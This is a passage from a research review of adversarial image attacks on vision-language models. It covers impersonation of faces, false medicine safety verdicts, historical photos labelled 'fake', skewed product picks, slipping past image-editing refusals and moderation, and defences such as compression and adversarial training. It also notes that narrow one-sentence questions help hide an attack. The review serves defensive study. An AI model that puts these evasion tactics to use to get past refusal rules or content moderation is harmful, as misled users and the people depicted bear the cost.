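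Similar people were easier to impersonate, and a difference in skin colour made impersonation harder than a difference in gender or age did. But the attackers in all four comparisons were young White men, so the experiment doesn't show whether Black men would find White targets equally hard to impersonate. Most faces in the recogniser's training data were White, which may explain part of the pattern.

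Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, found that people who share an attribute such as gender or race cluster together in a recogniser's embedding space. This may explain why some pairs are easier to confuse, since an alteration has less distance to cover within a cluster. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) also links success to how evenly a recogniser spreads faces out. One attack succeeded 33% of the time on one recogniser and 89% on another, and the paper attributes the higher rates to a less even spread. A pair that is easy for one model may therefore be hard for another.

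Other experiments suggest that the attacker's resources can matter more than resemblance to the victim. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), 25 people had a pattern of light projected onto their faces so that face recognisers would identify them as the actor Rowan Atkinson. Twenty-three succeeded against one recogniser and 21 against another. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, however, impersonation worked when attacker and victim had similar attributes, and two of the attackers each had victims they couldn't impersonate at all.

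Li, Khalil and colleagues also looked for a single alteration that works on several photographs of the attacker. Someone in front of a door camera would need this, but an attacker who posts a single picture online would not. With σ limited to 2, average success fell from 39.9% for one photograph to 2.28% for two and 0.6% for three.

### Few recent studies vary the target

Recent benchmarks use many source faces but few targets. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, took 1,000 faces from each of two collections and divided them among five target people. Their method redraws part of the face with an image generator, so its changes to the pixels aren't held to a small limit. It succeeded in 63% to 96% of cases, depending on the recogniser. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) divided 1,000 faces among four targets. With so few targets,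 one person who is unusually easy to imitate can raise the overall average, because that person is the target for a fifth or a quarter of the pictures.

Two papers compared targets. *Adv-CPG* (2025) tried four random target faces and reports that its method works regardless of the target, but the method visibly changes the portrait towards the target's features. *KVeil* (2026), which protects faces from video generators, compared six computer-generated target faces. Its face scores ranged from 59 to 67 on one generator and from 76 to 98 on another. The target with the highest score on the second generator came fifth on the first, so no single face was best for both. Video generators do a different job from chatbots, but this result suggests that a good target for Grok may not be a good one for Gemini.

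Impersonation tests can overstate success when the similarity threshold is too loose. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of thirteen published methods use the same four thresholds, which should let through 1% of strangers but let through 2.3% to 5.4% when the recogniser receives the whole photograph. In their tests, correcting the thresholds reduced the success rates of two published methods from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. In Ahmadieh and Karimian's control, one recogniser also matched 13.6% of the unaltered faces in one collection to the target. A badly set threshold could cause this, as could a target who resembles many people.

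### Models that decline to name people

GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not in the experiment because they refuse to name people. Refusing prevents the most direct harm, which is naming the wrong person, but the model can still misread the picture.

Zhang and colleagues showed Claude an AI-generated picture of a woman next to a copy altered to match an AI-generated man, and asked it to confirm that the two women were the same person. Claude declined to identify anyone but described two people of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same mistake. A rule against naming people does not protect against attacks on questions about someone's sex, age or build, because a model can answer those questions without naming anyone.

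A rule that covers only certain people is weaker still, because the model has to recognise them before it can apply the rule. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures to match ten AI-generated faces, then asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to draw the person smoking a cigar by a pool. The model refused every request with an unaltered photograph but accepted 86 of the 100 requests with an altered one. The attacker only needed to hide the public figure, and the 86% acceptance rate is close to the 84.4% hiding rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule against naming anyone doesn't have this weakness, because it applies regardless of whom the model perceives.

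Even that rule has exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues asked about the person in one altered news article, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 named Musk in every attempt.

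## Case reports of failure and partial success

Zhang and colleagues tested two altered news articles, including the one that led GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to name Musk. They also altered medicine packages, historical photographs, product pictures and portraits, usually with a perturbation size of 8/255. Most cases involve only one or two pictures, too few to give reliable success rates. But they include each model's prompt and answer, and show several failures that wouldn't be visible in an average.

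### Two news articles

The first article reported an arrest for drug dealing. The second was a New York Times report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, with his name in the headline. The researchers altered a screenshot of each to match a photograph of Musk, then asked who the person in the article was:

| Model | Arrest article | Article about Ahn's death |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | Named Musk | Named Musk |
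| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Named Musk | Named Musk |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Named neither Musk nor the true subject | Named Musk |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Named neither Musk nor the true subject | Named Ahn |
| GPT 5.4 | Declined to identify anyone | Named Musk |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Declined to identify anyone | Named Musk |

The attack worked on two models with the first article and on five with the second, although the second headline contained the right answer. Only Llama gave Ahn's name.

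Two of the three extra successes came from GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refused to answer about the first article but answered about the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models refused because the first article presented its subject as a drug dealer. Another possible reason is that only the second article had a name in its headline, which made the question look like a request to read the page, and a rule against recognising faces wouldn't cover that. Because the articles differ in both respects, the results can't separate these explanations. Testing an arrest report with a name in the headline and a harmless article without one could do so.

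Neither Gemini nor Llama named the true subject of the arrest article, which suggests partial success. But the researchers don't report what the models answered about the unaltered screenshot. If the man arrested was little known and the headline didn't name him, both models might have failed to identify him anyway.

When the researchers altered only the photograph in each article, the attack failed on every model. They think the models simply read the unaltered text. The smaller area may also matter. If the photograph fills a third of the screenshot, the attacker can change only a third of the pixels, and most of the patches the encoder processes stay unchanged.

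The attack failed when the question was "what does this article say about the person?", even though the whole screenshot had been altered. The model read the headline correctly, found the full article through a web search and gave the right name. The text was therefore still readable after the alteration, and the model had answered the "who" question using other information in the picture.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an experimental encoder that receives an instruction together with the picture. Depending on the instruction, its embedding can represent either the object shown or the words printed over it, which shows how separable the two kinds of information are. An instruction to ignore text made the encoder considerably harder to mislead with a printed label naming the wrong object. In ordinary designs, the language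 model would have to select between the object and the text.

### Medicine packages

Printed text also made it difficult to get a model to mistake medicine packages for something else. Zhang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit for these images from their usual 8/255 to 32/255. They give no success rates for limits in between, so the smallest perturbation that would have worked is unknown.

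One source image showed a package of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers altered the image to match Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, and asked the models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of the six models answered yes in all five attempts. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised Roaccutane and gave the correct warning.

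The other case went in the opposite direction. The source was a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller that doctors generally consider safe in pregnancy, and the target was Roaccutane. Grok 4.2 warned that the medicine could seriously harm the baby, which would have been correct for Roaccutane.

Images without printed text needed smaller perturbations. At the standard 8/255, Grok mistook a perturbed photograph of a pufferfish, which can be deadly if prepared at home, for an edible rockfish. It recommended cooking the fish and supplied a recipe.

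Rewriting the text itself seems harder still. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to alter document pages so that DeepSeek-OCR, an open model that transcribes pages, would output text of their choosing, but their pilot did not succeed. The model repeated or cut off text on some pages, but none of the nine completed runs that aimed only to ruin the transcription met the researchers' strict threshold for success. This is weak evidence about what a stronger attack could do, because theirs used only the model's output, not its internal calculations.

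The medicine attacks could succeed without rewriting anything, because any answer that gave the wrong safety verdict was enough, even if the model could still read parts of the label. Zhang and colleagues report that models often repeated some of the original text in their answers.

### How the wording can expose an attack

Asked an open-ended question about the altered Tylenol box, Grok gave a warning followed by a long explanation that named Roaccutane. A user holding a box of Tylenol would have had good reason to be suspicious. When the researchers added a request to answer in a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong verdict without naming Roaccutane.

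The wording therefore affected the article and medicine attacks in different ways:

| Altered picture | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| News article | Who is this person? | Wrong person, on most models |
| News article | What does the article say about the person? | Right person |
| Tylenol box | Is it safe in pregnancy, and can it harm the baby? | Wrong verdict, with the hidden target named |
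| Tylenol box | The same, in a single sentence | Wrong verdict, with no clue to the target |

The attack failed when the question about the article was changed, because the answer then depended on different information. The shortened answer about the medicine was still wrong, but it no longer contained evidence of the error. An attacker wants a question to which the target image provides a useful answer, and an answer short enough that nothing in it contradicts the source image.

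A yes-or-no answer is safer for the attacker than a paragraph, because each added detail could visibly contradict the picture. Suppose, as an invented example, that each detail independently has a 20% chance of doing so. An answer with one detail then exposes the attack 20% of the time, and an answer with five details exposes it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

Several of the published examples used narrow wording of this kind. The Roaccutane question asked for "the bottom line" without explanations, and a question about watches allowed only the answers "left", "middle" or "right". Success with those prompts is weak evidence that an attack would work when a worried user asks for details. On a public platform such as X, an attacker can post the narrow question first, but other users can still ask their own. The death-rumour example has the same weakness.

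Long answers can also mix details from the source and target images. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered images with full access to the open model Qwen3-VL. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps to match one of a cat, and the model described the cat lying on the steps. They call this semantic fusion. Anyone who looked at the picture would notice that the model had named the wrong animal, but a correctly described background could make a subtler error more believable.

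### Historical photographs and "fake news"

All these targets were pictures. For eight historical photographs, Zhang and colleagues instead used the phrase "fake news". The photographs showed:

- the Apollo 11 Moon landing
- the September 11 attacks
- the atomic bombings of Japan
- the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau
- Japan's surrender in 1945
- the assassination of John F. Kennedy
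- the state funeral of Shinzo Abe
- the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump

The researchers asked six models five times about each picture, which gives 40 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini then classified the answers, and an attack counted as successful if the model called the event fake:

| Model | Called the event fake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
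| GPT 5.4 | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the attack fooled every model except Claude in most cases, but it fooled Qwen in 19 of 40 answers, just under half. Their statement could still be true if they were counting pictures instead of answers, but they don't give the results for each picture.

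Every model reportedly failed at least once on seven of the eight pictures. Claude's 15 wrong answers therefore covered at least seven pictures, so it must have answered differently when asked again about the same picture. If each reply had the same independent 37.5% chance of being wrong, someone who asked three times would get at least one wrong answer 76% of the time, and could post only a wrong answer.

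The larger problem is that the researchers report no results for the unaltered photographs, and a model might call a genuine picture fake without any attack. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) documents that in March 2026 Grok repeatedly told a user that a real photograph of a fire in Glasgow was AI-generated. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (2025) found that ChatGPT occasionally made the same mistake, especially with artistic and studio photographs. Specialised detection tools also make it. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five, which together labelled authentic images as AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time.

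None of these figures is a baseline for the eight photographs. The models have probably seen such famous pictures many times in training, so their error rate on the originals may be close to zero. Asking the models whether each of the eight unaltered photographs was real would have been an easy way to check. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots that question about ten genuine press photographs, along with where and when each was taken and who took it (Chandrasekar, 2025, *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*).

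A second control would be just as useful. An altered photograph really has been manipulated, so some of the "fake" verdicts may be reactions to the noise, whatever phrase the alteration was meant to match. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking said the Moon landing picture was fake because it looked altered or synthetic. Zhang and colleagues also found that the three models that mistook an altered portrait for a different person could tell from the visible noise which picture had been manipulated.

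Matching the same photographs to an unrelated phrase, with the same perturbation budget, would help to settle this. If the models still called the events fake, the words "fake news" would have contributed little. It would also help to ask about the event and the file separately, since a model could be right that the file has been edited but wrong that the Moon landing never happened. For a reader who sees only the word "fake" under a picture of the Moon landing, the harm may be the same whether the word refers to the event or the file.

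### Product comparisons and other coarse goals

The product tests are easier to interpret, because for two of them the researchers first checked what the models recommended without an attack:

| Altered picture | Made to match | Alternative | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 watch | $10,000 Rolex | $440 Casio G-Shock | 8/255 | All models switched to the $50 watch |
| $400 Apple Watch | Toy watch made of candy | $280 Samsung watch | 4/255 | Most models switched to the Samsung |
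| Worn-out shoes | Nike Air Jordans | New shoes | 16/255 | Grok recommended the worn-out pair |
| Candy watch among Amazon search results | Apple Watch | Other smartwatches | 8/255 | ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy watch |

Before the attack, every model had chosen the G-Shock in the first comparison and the Apple Watch in the second. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that "most" models switched away from the Apple Watch and in another that all of them did. They don't report a comparison using unaltered images for the shoes or for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in AI agent. The shoes also produced a leak like the one with Tylenol, when Grok praised the "Air Jordan styling" of a worn-out, unbranded pair.

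A change of 4/255 reversed most recommendations about the Apple Watch, but a change of the same size almost never made a model name a chosen celebrity. A choice between two products has only two outcomes, so a small shift can reverse it. Suppose a model rates the Apple Watch at 0.80 and the Samsung at 0.72. Lowering the Apple Watch's rating by 0.10 reverses the recommendation, even if the model still recognises a smartwatch and never detects any candy. To make a model name Elon Musk, the attacker has to make his name more likely than every other name.

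Sabotaging a product is probably easier than promoting one. Anything that makes the Apple Watch look worse will help the Samsung, and random noise might be enough, though the researchers did not test it. Noise is unlikely to make a $50 watch look better than a G-Shock, so the $50 watch result is stronger evidence that the alteration conveyed something of the Rolex.

Attacks on comparisons between people can work the same way. The researchers altered a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo to match an overweight person, placed it next to an ordinary photograph of Musk and asked Grok 4.2 who was in better shape. It chose Musk for his "leaner physique". The attack only had to make Ronaldo appear less fit to the model, which did not need to mistake him for a particular person.

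Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar measured the difference between coarse and complete success on 469 pairs of everyday pictures. They asked Qwen3-VL whether the target was present, whether the source was present and what the main object was. The replacement counted as complete only if the model confirmed the target, denied the source and named the target as the main object:

| Budget | Model confirmed the target | Complete replacement |
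|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, the model confirmed the target four times as often as it fully replaced the source with the target. These attacks had full access to the model, so these perturbation sizes can't be applied to closed products. The pattern still supports the explanation for the watches, because an attack that only needs a trace of the target can succeed long before the source has disappeared.

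An attack can hide the source without making the model identify the target. With one method, at a perturbation size of 16/255, the model reported the source as absent in 31% of cases but identified the target as the main object in only about 0.5%. That would be useless for promoting a cheap watch as a Rolex, but it might be enough to keep a model from recognizing a competitor's product in a picture.

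In the Atlas case, the researchers replaced only the product's picture on the search page. This worked, although the similar approach of altering only the photograph in a news article had not. They had asked for a luxury watch, and Atlas described the candy watch as looking "more premium". Appearance was a reasonable basis for answering that question. If they had asked which listing was for a genuine Apple Watch, the text on the page might have prevented the mistake.

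One recommendation from three watches is also weak evidence, because a model choosing at random would pick the altered one a third of the time. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) uses a more careful design to test attacks on AI agents that operate a computer. The altered product appears in a row with four others chosen at random, so the chance level is 20%. In the more detailed tests, each altered picture appears five times in each of the five positions, with varying competitors, for a total of 25 trials. Varying the position prevents a preference for the middle one from looking like a successful attack.

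### Image editing

When a model edits an image, an attack can influence whether the model accepts the request without having the same effect on the picture it produces. The clearest example is the 86 accepted requests to draw a public figure smoking by a pool.

The researchers inspected a random 15% sample of the results by hand. Most of the pictures depicted the public figure exactly. In the rest, some facial features had changed, so the result only resembled the person. Zhang and colleagues show such partial likenesses of Taylor Swift, Mark Zuckerberg and Barack Obama. The same celebrity came out exactly with some AI-generated target faces and only approximately with others, so the quality of the likeness depended not only on who the celebrity was.

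These partial likenesses complicate the explanation that the safety check uses the embedding while the image generator uses the visible content. If the alteration didn't affect the generator, the choice of target face shouldn't matter. Some information about the target may reach the generator, or the generator may pick up the faint traces of the target that the alteration leaves in the picture. Image generators also change faces in unaltered photographs. The researchers couldn't measure how often this one does, because it refused every request that included an unaltered photograph of a public figure.

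In another case, hiding one person's identity was enough to harm someone else. The researchers gave Grok an unaltered photograph of Musk and a photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy that had been altered to match an AI-generated face. They asked for a picture of the police arresting the guiltier of the two, and Grok drew Musk's arrest. The attack didn't need to make Grok mistake Bundy for a specific person, because once Grok failed to recognise him, Musk was the only person it recognised.

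Reverse image search did not reliably correct such errors. For a photograph of Trump altered to match Musk, Google returned results about Musk. For the altered photograph of Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing returned only generic results. A text search had led to the right answer about the news article, but a search using the altered picture can reproduce the error.

Zhang and colleagues also found that altered pictures got past automated content moderation in most of their tests.

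### What hand-picked cases can show

The researchers chose the sources and targets by hand. They write that they wanted to illustrate a range of outcomes and that the examples are not cherry-picked, and they report failures, larger experiments and models that resisted the attacks. But the cases are not a random sample of the pictures people post online, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often an attack would work on another picture.

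A single successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that such attacks are impossible. The article about Ahn shows that a correct name in a headline doesn't always protect a model, and the Roaccutane case shows that a readable label doesn't either. Gemini recognised Roaccutane in one altered picture, but that failed attack proves much less, because Gemini might have been fooled with another photograph of the same package or a different target.

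Asking a model the same question five times about one picture gives a rough estimate of how much its answers vary for that picture, but no information about other pictures. The estimate is rough because five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate of 55%, which would produce five in a row about 5% of the time.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) show that a chosen example can mislead readers when the full results are missing. They altered seven pictures to make four small open models output phrases such as "visit www.example.com". Their main example looks like a serious attack on its own, because the model should have transcribed a screenshot of computer code but instead described a web browser and printed the attacker's web address.

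The same experiment produced 6,615 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair for the altered picture and one for the original. The answer changed noticeably in 66.4% of the pairs, but only 50 answers contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and only two, including the example, contained it more or less word for word. One model, BLIP-2, did not change its answer in any of 2,205 comparisons.

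Liu and Lao argue that screenshots and documents are easier to attack in this way, because when a model is already transcribing text, an added web address doesn't seem out of place. Their results support this only weakly. The scanned bill accounted for 13 of the 50 related answers and the code screenshot for 11, compared with 8 for a photograph of a dog. But the web page screenshot accounted for only 5, the same as a photograph of a cat, and the chat screenshot for none.

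Their attack used a different method and aimed for exact phrases, which are much harder to get than a wrong safety verdict, so its low success rate doesn't apply to the medicine or watch cases. The low rate does show why a striking example should be reported with the number of attempts made.

The average may not matter much to an attacker, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can try several sources and targets through a private account and publish only a combination that works, so they regard their own success rates as lower bounds. This argument is strongest when the attacker also writes the question. Testing the Tylenol picture with a request for one sentence doesn't show whether the attack would work when someone else asks for an explanation.

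## Tests of visibility, image processing and defences

An altered picture has to look ordinary to people, and the alteration has to survive any processing of the file before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations are not fully invisible. Even at 4/255 or 8/255, attacks on CLIP tend to leave faint features that people can see, particularly in high-resolution pictures. In some of their examples at 8/255 the alteration is barely noticeable, while in others, such as the article about Ahn's death, it is easier to see. These are the researchers' own impressions, not results from a test with viewers.

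They suspect that these traces partly explain why the attack transfers, as the noise picture of Musk smoking suggested. When Nie and colleagues amplified the alterations for three pairs of pictures, those made by O-Attack showed clean outlines of the target, while those made by older attacks looked fragmented or noisy. Zhao and colleagues also found clearer target shapes in their successful attacks than in their failures. A handful of pictures can't show that the shapes cause the transfer. If the shapes do cause it, an attacker can't remove every visible trace without losing some of the effect, although choosing a source and target with similar poses might make the traces harder to spot.

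### How often viewers notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds, each 224 by 224 pixels. Every participant judged 50 pictures, which were ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four altered by different amounts. Zhao and colleagues showed ten groups of viewers 25 pictures altered with M-Attack-V2 and 25 unaltered ones. Both teams told the viewers to look for alterations. The table gives the share of altered pictures that they spotted:

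| Budget | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 and 2/255 | Few | Not tested |
| 4/255 | More than half | Not tested |
| 8/255 | More than 80% | 27.4% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | 42% |

The results at 8/255 differ by a factor of three. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw each bird five times, so they could compare versions, and they had already seen examples of altered pictures. The alterations in that study also came from attacks on bird classifiers, which may leave a different texture. Zhao and colleagues' viewers seem to have been reluctant to call a picture altered, since they correctly identified 93% to 98% of the unaltered pictures. More suspicious viewers would have detected more alterations but also wrongly flagged more unaltered pictures.

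In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people saw altered pictures next to the originals and rated the difference as small up to 8/255 and as clearly larger at 16/255 and 32/255. People scrolling through social media have no original to compare with and usually aren't looking for alterations, so they probably notice them less often than the participants in any of these experiments.

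A larger perturbation makes an attack more likely to work but also more likely to be noticed. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on Grok 4.7 in 98% of cases at 8/255 and in 100% at 16/255. If success and visibility were independent, the chance that the attack works and a viewer misses it would be 0.98 × 0.726, or 71%, at 8/255, but only 58% at 16/255. On GPT-6 Astra, the attack succeeded in 44% of cases at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255, so the same calculation gives 32% and 39%. The best perturbation size for an attacker therefore depends on the model. Success and visibility probably aren't independent, because the clearest target shapes appeared in the successful attacks.

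None of these experiments varied image size or viewing time together with the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the best-known experiment with very short viewing times, measured people's mistakes instead of whether they detected the alteration. In it, 38 people saw pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds and made more errors on the altered ones. Flipping the alteration upside down before adding it kept its overall statistics the same but reduced the effect, so the errors did not come from noise alone. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an influence on people. A quick glance is therefore a poor safeguard, though people who look for longer can still recognise a source picture that a model misreads.

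Viewers probably could not tell what the model identifies in an altered image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate a machine's wrong label, but many of its pictures were patterns or static, not lightly altered photographs. A later study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and possible answers. A viewer may notice a strange texture in a photograph of a death cap without suspecting that the model identifies it as an oyster mushroom.

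### Why a pixel limit is a poor measure of visibility

In a second test by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks. All 40 were altered at 16/255, but the researchers said that exactly half were, and asked for the 20 most altered. The table sets the choices beside the average change that each attack made in the paper's benchmark:

| Attack | Average change, as a share of the full scale | Chosen as altered |
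|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 5.4% | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 6.0% | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 3.9% | 32% |
| M-Attack | 3.1% | 30% |

The participants had to choose half of the pictures, so these rates rank the attacks but don't show how many alterations people would notice unprompted. AnyAttack was much easier to spot than the older attack SSA-CWA, although both had the same limit and SSA-CWA changed the colour values more on average. Neither the largest nor the average change predicts visibility well.

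*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives part of the reason. A pixel limit applies equally to every pixel, while people care more about edges and important objects. Moving a page of black text one pixel to the side changes some values by 255, about 32 times the limit in an 8/255 attack, but hardly anyone would notice. A much smaller change can be obvious if it forms an outline in a clear sky.

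Habit seems to explain much of the limit's popularity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used a pixel measure of this kind. Half of those followed earlier papers, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the measure matched human perception. In the study's behavioural tests, no such measure did, and neither did several alternatives, including distances between a neural network's representations.

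*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found more support for measures based on neural networks. One of them, which compares pictures using a network trained on ordinary photographs, had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible people found a range of attacks. But these networks can be attacked too, like the models being tested. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that small alterations can reverse such a network's output on which pictures look alike without changing people's opinion, so tests with viewers remain the better evidence.

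### Screenshots, compression and resizing

Zhang and colleagues say that a screenshot of any altered picture in their paper is enough to mislead reverse image search. They give no success rates for screenshots, and misleading a search engine doesn't prove that a chatbot would also misread the screenshot.

Wang and colleagues measured four kinds of processing, using 1,000 pictures altered with SGHA-Attack at 8/255. One reduces each colour to 16 levels (4 bits), and another saves the picture as a JPEG at quality 75. ComDefend compresses the picture with a neural network and rebuilds it, while DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with an image generator. The table gives targeted success on six open models:

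| Model | No processing | 4-bit colour | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.7% | 74.4% | 25.1% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

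Averaged over the six models, JPEG compression reduced targeted success from 91% to 35%, and DiffPure reduced it to 16%. Untargeted success fell much less. It averaged about 98% without processing, 91% with 4-bit colour, 64% with JPEG, 55% with ComDefend and 44% with DiffPure. So processing often stops the model from reporting the target but doesn't restore a correct description.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the processing itself, but Wang and colleagues don't show how the models described unaltered pictures after the same treatment. On LLaVA, their weakest comparison attack had an untargeted success rate of 18.1% after DiffPure, while SGHA-Attack had 37.4%. DiffPure alone should therefore have caused errors in at most roughly 18% of cases, or the weaker attack would have scored higher. At least about half of SGHA-Attack's successes must then come from the attack.

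4-bit colour does so little partly because rounding erases some of the attack's changes but enlarges others. The 16 levels are 17 units apart on the scale from 0 to 255, so an original red value of 120 rounds to 119. If the attack raises the value to 127, it still rounds to 119 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 128, it rounds to 136, and a change of 8 becomes one of 17.

JPEG compression mattered less in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used their standard budget of 16/255 on commercial models:

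| Processing before M-Attack-V2's pictures reach the model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, light | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, heavy | 7% | 6% | 8% |

The larger budget may explain why these alterations survived JPEG compression better, but the models, attacks and scoring also differed. Ordinary JPEG compression is not a reliable defence. Heavy purification stopped nearly every attack, but Zhao and colleagues note that it comes close to generating a new picture.

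Evidence that alterations survive resizing and platform uploads is only indirect. The random cropping and resizing during optimisation should help an alteration survive similar changes later. Zhang and colleagues got wrong answers from Grok on X, so those alterations evidently survived the platform's handling. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured success before and after an upload. A picture that passes through several apps may be shrunk and compressed at each step.

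### Do the models notice?

In the side-by-side test with the AI-generated woman, three models identified the original and its altered copy as two different people. When Zhang and colleagues then asked which picture was manipulated, all three chose the altered copy and cited visible noise and artefacts, but none recognised it as a copy of the original.

With only one pair of pictures, three correct guesses would happen by chance one time in eight, but the remarks about noise suggest that the models weren't guessing. The information needed to detect the alteration seems to reach the models, but they don't use it when asked about the people shown. A platform could therefore also ask whether each picture shows signs of manipulation before it publishes an answer.

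That check would be harder than the test, in which the models were told that one of two pictures had been manipulated and could compare it with the original. In real use, most noisy pictures are ordinary ones, such as old scans, night photographs and screenshots of screenshots. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million pictures, it would flag 90 adversarial images and 9,999 ordinary ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

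A model can notice something odd in an image and still answer wrongly. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture, called one of Zhao and colleagues' images "glitchy". In another case it inspected a suspicious area more closely, but its final answer still resembled the target. This fits the finding that more reasoning effort did not reliably protect against the attacks.

A second AI model that checks a picture's content may make the same mistake as the first. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to flag unsafe images in four categories. O-Attack reduced GPT-5.5's average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Detecting manipulation requires looking for the alteration itself instead of asking a similar model what the picture shows.

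Specialised detectors have often failed against attackers who know about them. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which researchers evaded all ten detection methods they tested. An attacker with access to a detector can optimise an image for the detector's score as well as for similarity to the target. A secret detector is harder to evade, but an attacker can still submit several images and see which pass.

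### Training encoders on altered pictures

Adversarial training tries to fix the encoder itself. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for a training picture, y for the right answer, δ for the alteration and L for the error. Training then looks for

**minimum over θ** of the average of [**maximum over δ** of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

**subject to** |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

Adversarial training attacks the current model to find a damaging alteration for each picture, then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite the alteration. It repeats both steps throughout training. Each update requires several extra passes through the model to compute the attack.

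The model usually also gets worse at reading unaltered pictures. Redgrave and Czajka trained a classifier, ResNet-50, to tell 200 bird species apart. The table gives its accuracy against a strong set of attacks:

| Training | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 34.6% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial, with important areas left unaltered | 57.2% | 31.7% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

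Standard adversarial training reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than half and still gave it almost no protection against attacks at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's method, in the last row, recovered much of the lost accuracy but lost most of the little protection at 8/255. The trade-off was milder on an easier task with ten broad categories. There, adversarial training lowered one larger network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.6% to 83.9%, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 45.5%. Adversarial training seems to harm fine distinctions most, which could be a problem for encoders that have to tell medicines or people apart, though the experiment didn't test either.

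Researchers have applied the same idea to CLIP, usually by fine-tuning a pretrained encoder. A developer can then swap the hardened encoder into an existing vision-language model without changing the language model. *AdPO* (2025) fine-tunes with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 because larger ones often harm performance on unaltered images. Most attacks on commercial models use 8/255 or 16/255, which allow much larger changes than such an encoder is trained on.

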